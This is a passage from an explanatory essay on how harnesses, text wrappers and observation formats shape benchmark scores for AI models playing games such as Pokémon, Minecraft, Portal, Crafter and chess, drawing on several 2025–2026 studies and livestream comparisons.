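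Crafter was designed as a visual game, so a player using images would have to identify the cow, judge its distance and select it as relevant. The text wrapper does all of this for the player. Names also help, because a model that receives the word "lava" can draw on what it has read about lava, while an orange patch in a picture might be sand or autumn leaves.

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) has models write programs that extract the game state from a picture and then choose moves. The benchmark checks the extracted details against the true state and scores the play separately. Good extraction did not guarantee good play. For example, one model tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a measure of extraction but came tenth in strategy. A wrapper that supplies the state as text therefore removes a real skill from the test but leaves much of the difficulty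 of playing well.

Supporters of text reply that every display, including a screenshot, selects information from the game state and directs players' attention to certain things. Game artists give enemies bright outlines and put a number next to the hearts so that players don't have to count them. The case for text is especially strong for NetHack, which was designed for a text terminal and uses letters and punctuation marks to stand for monsters, walls and doors. The coloured tiles were added later.

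This reply shows that no display is neutral, but some help much more than others. The game's artists were not trying to raise a model's benchmark score, whereas someone writing a wrapper may know exactly which objects earn points. Paglieri and colleagues reduced that risk by using existing open-source wrappers for BabyAI, Crafter, NetHack and MiniHack. A grid avoids part of the problem because every visible tile gets a character, useful or not, although the legend still supplies the names. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) makes the perception aid a module that researchers can switch on or off to measure how much it contributes to a model's score.

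## The case for testing the model together with its tools

Some researchers would leave such aids on and score the whole system. They argue that people rarely use a model without software around it. If so, a score for the model alone measures a product that few people use. A programmer, for example, usually works with a model through a program that opens files for it, runs its code and summarises old messages when the conversation gets long. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that developers of frontier models build dedicated harnesses of this kind, such as Codex and Claude Code, and that changing only the harness can make a large difference to performance.

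Another part of the argument is that a harness can easily fix some of a model's weaknesses. A language model may not reliably keep track of where it has been, but a short program can record every tile the character has stood on and print the list each turn. Without that list, an agent on the farm might get lost before spending any money, and a test meant to measure its budgeting would not do so.

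The best-known examples are runs of the early Pokémon games, in which the player crosses towns, caves and mazes to win badges from gym leaders.

### What the Claude and Gemini harnesses supplied

In the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon, run by Anthropic employee David Hershey, Anthropic's models play Pokémon Red. Anthropic promoted the game as a benchmark when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The stream inspired Joel Z, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, to start Gemini Plays Pokémon, which uses the nearly identical Pokémon Blue.

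*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) compares the two models' harnesses as they stood that April. Both sent the model a screenshot with extra information drawn over it, along with key values from the game's memory. Both also let the model save notes, turned its text into button presses, helped it find paths and summarised the history when it grew too long. Occasionally, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's play, following a prompt meant to get the first copy out of common failures.

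*Research Notes* (2025) describes why an anonymous experimenter, starting from Hershey's basic published code, added overlays and other aids. Claude could hardly use the navigation tool at first because it could not identify individual tiles, so the experimenter wrote coordinates on the screenshot. The experimenter then added a tool for attaching permanent labels to places, such as where a door led, and later coloured impassable tiles red and passable ones cyan, because models kept calling open ground a building and searching it for a door. The harness also printed the character's location, read from the game's memory. Without it, the models freely invented a location, and even with it they sometimes argued that the printed location must be wrong.

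Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, list what the streams supplied around mid-2025, including a third one for OpenAI's models:

| Stream | Sent with the picture | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, the party's statistics | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Object positions, tile properties, where the character can walk | Pathfinder agent, code execution, tools the model made itself | Notepad, map markers, "mental map" |
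| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, the party's statistics, money, tile colours | Button presses, a minimap the model built itself | Goal tracker, notepad |

Gemini also received a minimap in text. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* considers the minimap and the more detailed labels a significant advantage, since neither model could read the screen well. It says Claude had the advantage in navigation, because Claude could pick a tile on the screen and the tool would walk the character there. Gemini mostly steered itself until 14 April, when Joel Z gave it a second copy of Gemini to find paths. That copy did a breadth-first search in its reasoning, considering every tile one step away, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reached the target.

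A commenter on the post thought Gemini had the better navigation tool. Claude's worked only for tiles on the screen, so Claude still had to figure out how to get around a long wall. Gemini's could plan a route across half a map if Gemini had already explored the tiles on the way.

### 68,000 actions against 215,000

The dispute began when Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, announced Gemini's progress in April 2025. He wrote that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness". Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the game as Claude with fewer actions, about 68,000 compared with about 215,000 in Claude's current run.

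The action counts make the gap look larger than it is. Claude had picked up a useful item at about 118,000 actions and had been largely stuck for the 97,000 actions since then. A pathfinder that crosses a familiar maze in one or two turns also lowers the count without improving the model's judgement. Gemini was still ahead, but its harness might have accounted for much of the lead.

Joel Z thought so too. "Please don't consider this a benchmark", he wrote on the stream's page, explaining that the two models had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." He defended the changes he made during the run as part of developing the framework and said he gave no walkthroughs. The closest he admitted to giving a specific hint was telling Gemini to talk to one character twice to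 get a key. He also tried telling Gemini to stay on one floor of a hideout and solve its maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

Hershey said he had deliberately avoided "hyper engineering" his harness, and that building a better program for beating Pokémon with Claude in the loop would be trivial. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, he doubted that the game would remain a useful benchmark inside Anthropic, because Claude might need only a few more skills to finish it.

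*Research Notes* offers a fairer, though small, comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in essentially the same harness. In the opening room, all three usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the stairs. Gemini was somewhat better at recognising buildings and people, while Claude was better at dropping a mistaken belief. On one attempt o3 went directly to the stairs, but elsewhere it took 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, while wrongly believing that it was looking at a Pokémon Center.

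The experimenter was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. These runs covered only the early game, so they can't show which model is better, but they give no sign of a gap as large as the one between the streams. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time new models would be out.

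Later runs were no easier to compare. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps in 2025, but Karten and colleagues point out that the projects count "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions. Claude did not finish the game until May 2026, when its harness no longer included the critic or the hints about the visuals and its prompt gave less general advice. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) warns that other parts had changed too, and that nobody knows how earlier Claude models would have done in the new version. Still, Claude had finished without some of its earlier supports, and a month later Anthropic announced the FireRed run from raw screenshots.

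### Changing one part at a time

The trouble with comparing the streams can be put in a line of algebra. Write score(m, h) for the result of model m in harness h, with h_G for Gemini's harness and h_C for Claude's. The gap between the streams is then

score(Gemini, h_G) − score(Claude, h_C) = [score(Gemini, h_G) − score(Claude, h_G)] + [score(Claude, h_G) − score(Claude, h_C)]

Only the model changes in the first bracket, and only the harness changes in the second. Both brackets include Claude's result in Gemini's harness, so without that run nobody can tell how much the model and the harness each contributed.

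Karten and colleagues set out to make such comparisons possible. They describe every system by five parts: the state information it receives, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its own decisions, and any fine-tuning of the model. They also provide a standard task: reaching and defeating the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald through 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model thinks. The environment supplies the picture and some facts about the character's Pokémon, such as their levels and health, but not the solutions to puzzles or the positions of moving obstacles.

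They first kept the harness fixed and changed the model. Their own open-source harness includes a pathfinder, a knowledge base and separate agents for battles, gym puzzles and criticism of past decisions. Of the five frontier models they ran in it, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours and 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 22 minutes for an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed every milestone, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini models and Claude. The ranking partly reflects how quickly the models reply, since Gemini 3 Flash took more actions than Gemini 3 Pro yet finished sooner.

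Karten and colleagues then changed the harness, running the task with the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The underlying models were the same, but the agents lost coherence over thousands of decisions and often made wrong assumptions about their progress. They list the same state information (the picture, a map, the party and the bag) for both set-ups, and the coding harnesses also had a pathfinder. The difference therefore probably lay in memory, planning and feedback, which a comparison of observations alone would not reveal.

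Without a harness, the models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues conclude that a harness is a prerequisite for any progress. That was true of the models they tested, but it is no longer true of the strongest models if Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with as little help as Anthropic described.

In the 2025 competition that accompanied the benchmark, teams could design their own systems. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the end, and the two fastest had trained specialised neural networks by reinforcement learning. The fastest entry that used a language model in a harness took 1 hour 29 minutes. It extracted the walkable tiles from the game's memory and computed routes across them.

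A team called Deepest ruled out hidden map data and let its pathfinder use only tiles the agent had already observed. Its agent took just over two hours to finish but needed only 649 steps, the fewest of any finisher. The two systems differed in too many other ways for their times to show how much the map data helped. Deepest also gave its agent a good deal of human advice through a guidebook, which named the best starting Pokémon for the first gym, and reference pictures of buildings it had to find.

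### What the modules do in lmgame-Bench

lmgame-Bench, a benchmark of six games including Tetris, Super Mario Bros. and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, pairs its optional perception aid with a memory module. Hu and colleagues added these after finding that models misread even simple boards and repeated their mistakes.

The memory module stores past states, actions and rewards and prompts the model to reflect on its errors. The perception module turns the picture into a character grid or a list of objects with their positions. With these modules, the models improved in every game and performed clearly better than random play.

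A practical argument for a harness is that it can separate models' scores from those of random play. When two models do no better than random key presses, their ranking is mostly luck, so a test with a harness can reveal differences that a test without one cannot. Hu and colleagues publish separate leaderboards for results with and without the harness.

However, what a gain from the perception module means depends on how the module works. It may ask a model to describe the picture, so the agent still depends on a model's ability to see, or it may read the state from the game program, as a text wrapper does. Neither kind of help solves every problem. In Super Mario Bros., models correctly planned to jump over a pipe but chose the wrong jump length, even with a record of their earlier moves.

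### Portal and Minecraft in autumn 2026

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game in which the player crosses rooms by opening linked doorways on their surfaces. The run took 23 hours and 43 minutes. An enthusiast called CozyBlaze built the software that connected the model to the game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model received screenshots and information about the character's position.

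*Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) describes the setup, based on the project's public notes. Each round, the model received a screenshot 360 pixels high, the character's exact coordinates and the camera angle. It then planned how far to turn, how long to hold each key and when to jump or fire a portal. The game stayed paused until the plan was ready, ran while the software carried it out, and then paused again. CozyBlaze supplied no walkthrough or puzzle hints and disabled web search.

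The coordinates and camera angle are privileged state that helps an agent aim and check whether it has moved as intended. They do not give the location of an exit, a button or a suitable wall, so the model still had to find those in the pictures. The pause removed the need for quick reactions. The run is therefore good evidence that a general model can solve a long series of spatial puzzles when it always knows its position, though knowledge of walkthroughs for such a famous game may also have helped. The run took 3,336 tool calls, which would cost about $571 at list prices, and CozyBlaze said it should not count as a benchmark.

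The four Gemini 4 agents that finished Minecraft saw no pictures. Faldor and colleagues explain that each agent wrote a short program, ran it and read the text it returned, such as the agent's position, health and inventory, what it had found, or an error message. Through Mineflayer, a program could get the exact position of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock. It could also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. A pathfinding plugin planned routes around obstacles. An agent could order its character to mine every iron ore within 16 blocks without having seen any.

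In a test of searching for ore, that would be shortcut information. But it did not cover the whole world, and the agents still had to find the stronghold, an underground structure that contains the portal to the dragon. Items called Eyes of Ender fly towards the nearest stronghold, and one agent threw two of them from different places. Its program recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed. The calculated point was 1.3 kilometres from the agents' village and within 43 metres of the portal room.

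Faldor and colleagues gave the agents no Minecraft strategy and no game tools beyond Mineflayer and its plugin. Their paper describes a single run on Easy difficulty, in which the players died 605 times. They say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also cite two recent community projects that killed the dragon. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other used a fixed world chosen for speedruns, on Peaceful difficulty. All three systems had "beaten Minecraft", but with quite different amounts of help from their developers.

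### Crediting the model or the engineer

Critics object that such results credit the model with the engineer's work. PokeBotBad, a conventional program with no language model, finished a Pokémon speedrun in 1 hour and 48 minutes in 2017. If a harness offered that program as a tool, any model able to call it could "beat Pokémon". The harnesses on the streams did far less. But Joel Z took a small step in that direction when he added a pathfinder after Gemini could not solve a maze, even though the pathfinder was itself a copy of Gemini.

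*Research Notes* proposes that a harness may make up for things the model was clearly not built for, such as long-term memory and good vision, as long as the model does most of the reasoning and deciding itself. This limit is hard to apply. The experimenter told the models to label every door they went through, then asked readers whether this was a fair amount of help. A later version, described in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* (2025), printed "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored tile. The label serves as memory by recording where the agent has not been, but it also suggests where to go next, which is the kind of decision the limit mostly leaves to the model.

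Supporters of harnesses reply that models can still compete fairly if they all use the same published harness. The engineer's work is then the same for every model, and anyone can inspect it. The streams of April 2025 did not meet this condition, since neither harness had been published in full and Joel Z was changing his during the run. Karten and colleagues' harness is open source. CozyBlaze also published the Portal controller and cleaned logs, so others could test a different model on the same game.

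Comparing models in one harness shows which does better there, but the ranking may change in another. Suppose one model explores the farm well but wastes its money, while a second budgets carefully but gets lost. The second may win if both receive the shop's coordinates, and the first may win if neither does.

Using identical code for every model can also put some at a disadvantage. In the experiments for *Research Notes*, o3 did not reliably read information returned by a tool call, so the experimenter put it in a user message instead. Gemini needed all the text it received joined into one block to consistently take the screenshot into account. With a single format, one or both would have looked like worse players than they were. Small adjustments like these seem fair as long as the designer publishes them with the scores.

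The model could also do the engineering itself. A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggested this in April 2025, but the post's author doubted that the models of the time understood their own flaws well enough. Eighteen months later, the Gemini agents in Minecraft wrote 42 helper functions for themselves. One agent discovered a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and warned the others, and a function with the fix appeared in 655 of the team's programs. The model deserves credit for that function, but not for Mineflayer's exact positions for blocks behind rock, which came from the people who wrote the library before the run began.

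## How much of a score depends on seeing rather than deciding

Supporters of screenshots and supporters of text disagree first about whether a model that plays badly from screenshots does so because it misreads them. If misreading is the cause, the same model should play much better from text. If the model reads the screen well enough but chooses badly, text should make little difference.

To test how much of a score depends on seeing rather than deciding, researchers usually run a modality ablation, which repeats the same tasks with the picture or the text removed or replaced. These ablations are easy to run, but the results are hard to interpret because the text rarely contains the same facts as the picture.

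### Format and content

Suppose an agent playing a farming game from screenshots fails to buy seeds, then succeeds when its designers replace the screenshots with text that includes the line "shop entrance: (41, 20)". It may have failed at first because it could not read the screenshots, or because the shop was never in them. The designers changed both the format of the observation and its content, the facts the agent could use.

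A third condition would separate the two effects. Call it matched text, a description of only what the screenshot shows. Then

score(full text) − score(picture) = [score(matched text) − score(picture)] + [score(full text) − score(matched text)]

The first bracket is the effect of format and the second is the effect of content. Few game studies include matched text, partly because it is hard to write. A phrase like "3 tiles west" is more exact than what most players can judge by eye, and any description leaves out some of the picture.

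In ROAR, the shooting game with coins and turrets, the text adds a global state, shared by all the agents, that gives the coordinates of every coin and turret and the exact range of the turrets' guns. The text omits the obstacles that fill the arena, which the picture and the minimap show. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a level for one agent and a level for four cooperating agents, with the game waiting for each reply. The model averaged 0.27 out of 1 with text alone, 0.69 with pictures alone and 0.86 with both.

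The model evidently did better with a view of the arena than with exact coordinates for every coin. Aiming is probably one reason. With a picture, the model can turn until the crosshair covers a turret, but with text it has to work out the angle from coordinates, and the prompt told it to reply with only an action. It hit its target with 79% of its shots when given pictures and 11% when given text. The text also left out obstacles, which may have hurt its score. Its low score with text therefore does not prove that it makes bad decisions.

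The gap almost disappeared when the game kept advancing every quarter of a second while the model generated its reply, with scores of 0.12 from text and 0.15 from pictures. The model typically took about 1.5 seconds to respond to text and 2.9 seconds to respond to a picture, so the faster replies may have offset some of what the text lacked.

### LiveCraft's interfaces and clocks

LiveCraft, the Minecraft benchmark from November 2026, allows a more careful comparison because Xie and colleagues varied the observation, the actions and the clock separately. Their main comparison uses eight stages of Minecraft's survival game, from gathering wood to fighting the Ender Dragon. Each stage starts in a prepared world with the equipment it requires, so an agent that cannot mine iron can still attempt the dragon fight. Each stage has 7 to 15 checkpoints, and the score is the percentage the agent reaches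 within two hours.

The Screen interface provides screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. The Basic interface replaces these with 26 tools. Some return text, such as a recipe, a map of places the character has already seen, or its health, position and inventory. One searches the loaded part of the world for blocks that are not hidden from view. Others carry out small actions, such as walking to a point up to 64 blocks away, mining one block within reach or crafting one item. Xie and colleagues designed these tools to approximate what an ordinary player can do nearby, but an ordinary player sees only a 70-degree slice of the world and cannot search it for blocks by name.

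The Macro interface adds privileged state, such as ores buried in rock, and much more automation. A single command can find, reach, mine and pick up a given number of blocks. Other commands craft an item along with all its components, search for the stronghold or attack the dragon.

Each interface can run in real time or on a turn-based clock. In real time, an average of 14 to 44 seconds of game time passed between a Screen agent's actions, depending on the model. On the turn-based clock, the world moves only while an action is under way. This removes slow replies as a direct cause of failure, but time spent thinking still counts toward the two-hour limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got through only 7 minutes of game time per stage on the turn-based clock, compared with 81 in real time.

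No Screen agent completed a stage, whether or not the world paused. Three models' average scores rose by 4 to 9 points when it paused, while DeepSeek's fell from 27.7 to 21.0.

### Five combinations of observation and action

Xie and colleagues then kept the world paused and changed what the agents saw and how they acted. The scores are averages over the eight stages:

| Observation | Actions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash |
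|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Screenshots and state | Keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Text | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Screenshots | Tools | 32.6 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Text | Tools | 81.0 | 75.7 | 70.5 | 45.2 |

In the second row, the agent gets each screenshot with a few lines of text giving its position, direction, health, hunger, inventory and the block it is pointing at. Every model improved, and Claude improved most, by 17.4 points. The health and hunger lines change only the format, since the screen already shows both as bars. Other lines add information, such as exact coordinates and the full inventory when the inventory screen is closed. Xie and colleagues did not test the two kinds separately, so Claude's gain can't be attributed to better reading of the screen alone.

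Giving models only text, without screenshots, roughly doubled the scores of DeepSeek and GLM and also raised GPT-6 Astra's. Xie and colleagues conclude that visual perception is still a bottleneck for most of the models they tested. That is plausible, but their text condition uses the Basic interface's observations, which include the block search and the map of places already seen, so some of the gain may come from information outside the visible frame and from better memory.

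Claude scored almost the same from text as from screenshots, but perception still seems to matter for this model. It did much better with screenshots and state together, and lost 17.2 points when text alone replaced that combination. Xie and colleagues suggest that Claude gets spatial layout from the pictures that a list of blocks does not convey. If so, the text and screenshot scores were close because the useful facts Claude gained from text offset the layout it lost.

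Xie and colleagues also had a model label the main cause of each failure. Among the 64 stage runs with the Screen interface under both clocks, it attributed 15 failures to poor control and 14 to getting lost. With the Basic interface, those numbers were 2 and 4. There was no label for misreading the screen, so an agent that walked past a cave it failed to recognise would probably count as lost.

### Why the two effects do not add up

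The fourth row of the table, screenshots with tools, makes it possible to check whether observation and action have independent effects. For Claude, switching from screenshots to text while keeping the keyboard and mouse added 0.2 points. Switching from keyboard and mouse to tools while keeping the screenshots cost 5.8. If the effects were independent, making both changes would give

38.4 + 0.2 − 5.8 = 32.8

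The actual score was 81.0, which is 48.2 points higher. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it can be calculated directly from the four scores:

81.0 − 38.6 − 32.6 + 38.4 = 48.2

Text therefore adds 0.2 points to Claude's score when it plays with a keyboard and mouse, but 48.4 points when it plays with tools. Neither figure is the true share of the score that depends on seeing. The same calculation gives an interaction of 47.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 19.5 for DeepSeek and close to zero (−2.9) for GLM.

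A likely reason is that text and tools use the same terms. If the text gives a tree's coordinates, the agent can copy them into a command to walk there. With a keyboard and mouse, it has to turn the coordinates into a camera movement and decide how long to hold a key. With screenshots and tools, it has to pick out the tree by pixel position, so it still depends on accurate vision. Xie and colleagues similarly conclude that better actions help much more once perception is no longer the main limit on performance.

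The interaction may also be partly an artefact of how Xie and colleagues built the fourth condition. The character controlled by tools has no game window, so the screenshots come from a spectator's camera that follows it. These lack the usual on-screen display, so the software draws a strip along the bottom with health, hunger and item names. It also converts each pixel the agent chooses into a target in the world, and shows chests and furnaces as separate pictures. Any of these arrangements could lower an agent's score even if it saw and decided well. The researchers suggest this as an explanation for Claude's lower score with tools.

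GPT-6 Astra's score of 15.8 also partly measures persistence, because it ended all 16 of its Screen stage runs itself, after 5 to 56 of the available 120 minutes, reporting each time that it had not completed the objective. But giving up sooner cannot explain why it did so much better with text and tools, where it achieved far more in each turn and took an average of 74 turns per stage, compared with 75 with screenshots and a keyboard.

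GLM gained nothing from tools when it already had text. But it ran out of time on six of the eight stages when it had both, so tools might have helped if it had been given more time.

### Macro tools and single runs

With the Macro tools and a paused world, DeepSeek scored 95.5, GLM 83.8, Claude 94.1 and GPT-6 Astra 87.2. DeepSeek, which had scored 21.0 from the screen, slightly outscored Claude. These results show that all four models can put survival routines in a sensible order, but they are weak evidence of how well the models would find ore or fight a dragon themselves, because the routines carry out most of those tasks.

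Results from 20 maps built by Minecraft players support this reading. The maps include mazes, jumping courses and puzzles, where the survival routines help little. In real time, Claude averaged 10.8 with the Screen interface, 28.4 with Basic tools and 39.6 with Macro tools. The other three models each scored less than four points higher with Macro tools than with Basic tools.

Xie and colleagues ran each task only once in each setting, so small differences in these scores may be chance. DeepSeek scored the same in both settings on seven of the eight stages, but in the stage about stone tools and food it scored 76.9 in real time and 23.1 in the paused world, which lowered its average by 6.7 points. It may have been unlucky, or it may have run out of time, since the paused run covered so little of the game.

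Claude's loss of 5.8 points with tools and screenshots is smaller than that, and GLM's gain of 2.3 from added state is smaller still, so neither should count as evidence of a real effect. The interactions of nearly 50 points are much too large to come from one unusual stage, because one stage would have to change by 384 points, on a scale that ends at 100, to move an eight-stage average by 48.

### Comparisons from 2025

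In earlier tests with simpler games, models often gained a great deal from text but still played badly. *V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text description of the game state on one easy level each of Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and Pong, in which the player returns a ball with a paddle. The games paused for each decision, so reaction speed did not matter.

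| Player | Pong, no text | Pong, with text | Flappy Bird, no text | Flappy Bird, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 3.89 | 0.57 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | over 10 | 0.42 | 4.89 |

Random play scored 0.52 in Flappy Bird and 0.18 in Pong, while people scored over 10 in both. GPT-4o was barely better than random at either game from pictures alone. Its ability to decide could hardly affect its score because it had no usable picture of what was happening. Text raised its Flappy Bird score to 4.55, still less than half the human level, so vision was not its only problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, passed 10 in Pong once it had text. The small Qwen model gained little from text in Pong and scored lower with it in Flappy Bird, perhaps because it could not use the extra information.

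Zheng and colleagues also sorted 494 of GPT-4o's responses by hand and found that perception errors were the most common, especially misjudged directions. But some apparent vision problems may come from the way a model uses its history. In Flappy Bird, Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave a new response only about once every 19 turns, compared with once every 1.6 turns for GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues call this anchoring bias, in which the model relies on its earlier descriptions and misses small changes in the picture. Such a model might read the latest frame correctly if shown it without the history.

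Sharper screenshots did not solve the problem either. When Zheng and colleagues increased screenshot height from 360 to 480 pixels, the larger Qwen model's average across five games rose only from 21.7% to 22.8% of the human score, and the smaller model's average fell slightly.

*Orak*, also from 2025, similarly concluded from a wider range of games that models did not yet benefit enough from visual input. This fits BALROG's results, in which adding a picture often made 2024 models play worse. But text changes the task more in some of Orak's twelve games than in others. In the card game Slay the Spire, the text lists the player's cards, health and energy, all of which the game already displays as words or numbers. In Super Mario, it gives the coordinates and sizes of obstacles and enemies, which a player must judge by eye. A model that improves with text in both games may therefore do so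 for different reasons.

### The same chess moves in words and pictures

A test outside video games comes closer to matched text. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2026; first posted in 2025) gave models a chess position in text, followed by ten moves, and asked for the final position. The moves came either in standard notation, such as "e2e4", or as pictures of the same moves, so only the format changed.

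Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 96.1% of the squares right from notation and 70.2% from pictures, which is below the 74.9% it would have got by ignoring the moves and repeating the starting position. When Cohen and Mooney asked the model to think step by step, its score from the same pictures rose to 96.2%, compared with 99.5% from notation. It could evidently recognise most of the moves, but had trouble using them to update the board unless it wrote out the steps. Cohen and Mooney also attribute most of the gap they found to visual reasoning rather than perception.

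A model can recognise an object in a picture and still fail to use that information. In a game, this failure might look just like misreading the screen, which makes the original question harder to answer with a yes or no.

In a second task, models had to track a ball under three cups as the cups changed places. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o found the ball about a third of the time, no better than guessing, whether it was given text or pictures. When a model fails at a task in both formats, comparing its scores cannot show whether it also has trouble perceiving the pictures.

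Two newer reasoning models nearly closed the gap between notation and pictures in chess. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 99.9% from notation and 99.5% from pictures, while GPT-5.2 scored 98.0% from notation and 99.3% from pictures. The pictures were clear diagrams of single moves, so these scores don't establish that the models can read a crowded game screen equally well. But the 2025 results are a poor guide to the limits of later models.

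### Replacing perfect perception with a model's own

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, from November 2026, takes the opposite approach, giving models perfect perception and then removing it. A model writes a program to play each of 16 browser games. In the standard test, the researchers supply the perception code and helper functions that the program uses. The perception code turns each frame into accurate details, such as an obstacle's position, and a helper function might use them to report whether it is safe to jump. In the ablation, the model has to write the perception code and helper functions itself.

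Scores on this benchmark run from 0 for the worst result among the tested models to 1 for the best. GPT-5.6 Luna's average fell from 0.255 to 0.013 and Qwen 3.6 Plus's from 0.600 to 0.052. The program expects the same kinds of facts in both conditions, which avoids one problem with comparing text and pictures, but the model's own code supplies those facts less accurately. GPT-5.6 Luna's perception code was 79% accurate, but even occasional errors about a pipe's height can end a game of Flappy Bird.

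Much of the drop in scores could come from poor helper functions, even if the perception code worked well, because the researchers replaced both at the same time. When they removed the helper functions but left perception perfect, the scores fell to 0.036 and 0.120. The drop therefore doesn't show that perception accounts for more than 90% of the score.

Writing code that reads a picture is also different from reading it directly. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.052 with its own perception code. In another test, it looked at the screen repeatedly during play instead of writing a program in advance, and scored 0.357. The comparison is not exact, because a model that stays in the game can also revise its decisions. But it suggests that Qwen could extract considerably more information from the screen directly than through its code.

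### When text helps

Text tends to help most when a model can choose a good move from a few exact facts that it cannot get from the picture. In Pong, for example, a player mainly needs to know where the ball and paddle are. In LiveCraft, text helped three of the four models much more when they could act on it through tools.

Structured text is less useful when layout matters and the text describes the layout poorly, as in ROAR. It also cannot make a slow model react in time. On six LiveCraft maps that required quick jumps, falls or fights, no real-time setting averaged more than 5 points. On the 14 slower maps, Basic tools raised the average from 9.6 to 28.0.

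Models differ partly because they have learned to use pictures and text to different degrees. Cohen and Mooney trained a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, by reinforcement learning on their tracking tasks. Training on one format improved its results in that format but not reliably in the other. A model trained extensively on screenshots may therefore lose more when they are removed, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, while a model with weaker vision may score better without them. Size also matters, since the larger models in V-MAGE generally gained more from text.

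To find out why a particular model fails, a benchmark designer has to test it with the controls it will actually use. On the farm, the designer could give the model either the screenshot or a text description of only the tiles visible in it, leaving out the shop until it comes into view, and run each version several times. If the model finds the shop from text but not from screenshots, it probably has trouble seeing or using what it sees. If it fails with both, adding the shop's coordinates would show whether it can buy seeds when it doesn't have to search for the shop.

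## How much a map changes a test of exploration

How much the shop's coordinates would raise an agent's score in a test of exploration depends on the size of the map, how much of the map the agent sees at once and how many moves the agent gets.

### A search with and without coordinates

This example uses invented numbers. An open map measures 49 by 49 tiles, or 2,401 tiles, and the target is on one tile picked at random. The agent sees a 7×7 block of tiles centred on itself and has 150 moves of one tile each. It starts near a corner, three tiles in from two edges, so that its view just fits on the map.

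The agent sees 49 tiles before it moves. If it then sweeps back and forth in strips seven tiles wide, each move brings seven new tiles into view. By the end of its budget it has seen

(49 + 7 × 150) / 2401 ≈ 46%

of the map. Once the target comes into view, the agent needs up to six more moves to reach it, so it arrives in about 44% of runs. No other search method could see more of the map in 150 moves, because a single step never reveals more than seven new tiles. An agent that wanders back over old ground will see less.

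If the observation includes the target's coordinates, the agent walks straight there, which takes about 42 moves on average and never more than 90, so it always succeeds. Its success rate more than doubles because it no longer has to search, even though its decisions are no better.

With more moves, the advantage would shrink. A full sweep takes 336 moves, so with a budget of 350 both agents would find every target and differ only in how many moves they took. Real game worlds also contain clues, such as paths that usually lead somewhere, so a sensible agent can do better than a sweep that treats every tile as equally likely. Walls matter too, because coordinates give a direction but not a route.

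### A maze with the fog removed

Many games hide the parts of a map that the player has not explored, a feature known as fog of war. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmpirBench*, switched it off in a maze of nine tiles by nine. The agent has to reach an exit and can collect five coins on the way. Harder levels add two moving monsters, and the hardest also require a key. Each model played 90 games with a local view and 90 with the whole maze visible:

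| Model | Success, local view | Success, whole maze | Steps, local view | Steps, whole maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% | 93.3% | 34.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 38.4 | 18.5 |

Showing the whole maze removed three-quarters of GPT-4.1's failures, but only about a quarter of Qwen2.5's. Qwen2.5 still failed 38 of 90 games with this view, so it evidently had problems besides finding things. The full view presumably also showed the monsters from farther away, so some of the gain may be unrelated to searching.

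Both models needed only about half as many steps. The effect on success might be greater in a larger maze. This one is so small that GPT-4.1 uncovered about 84% of it, on average, even with the local view.

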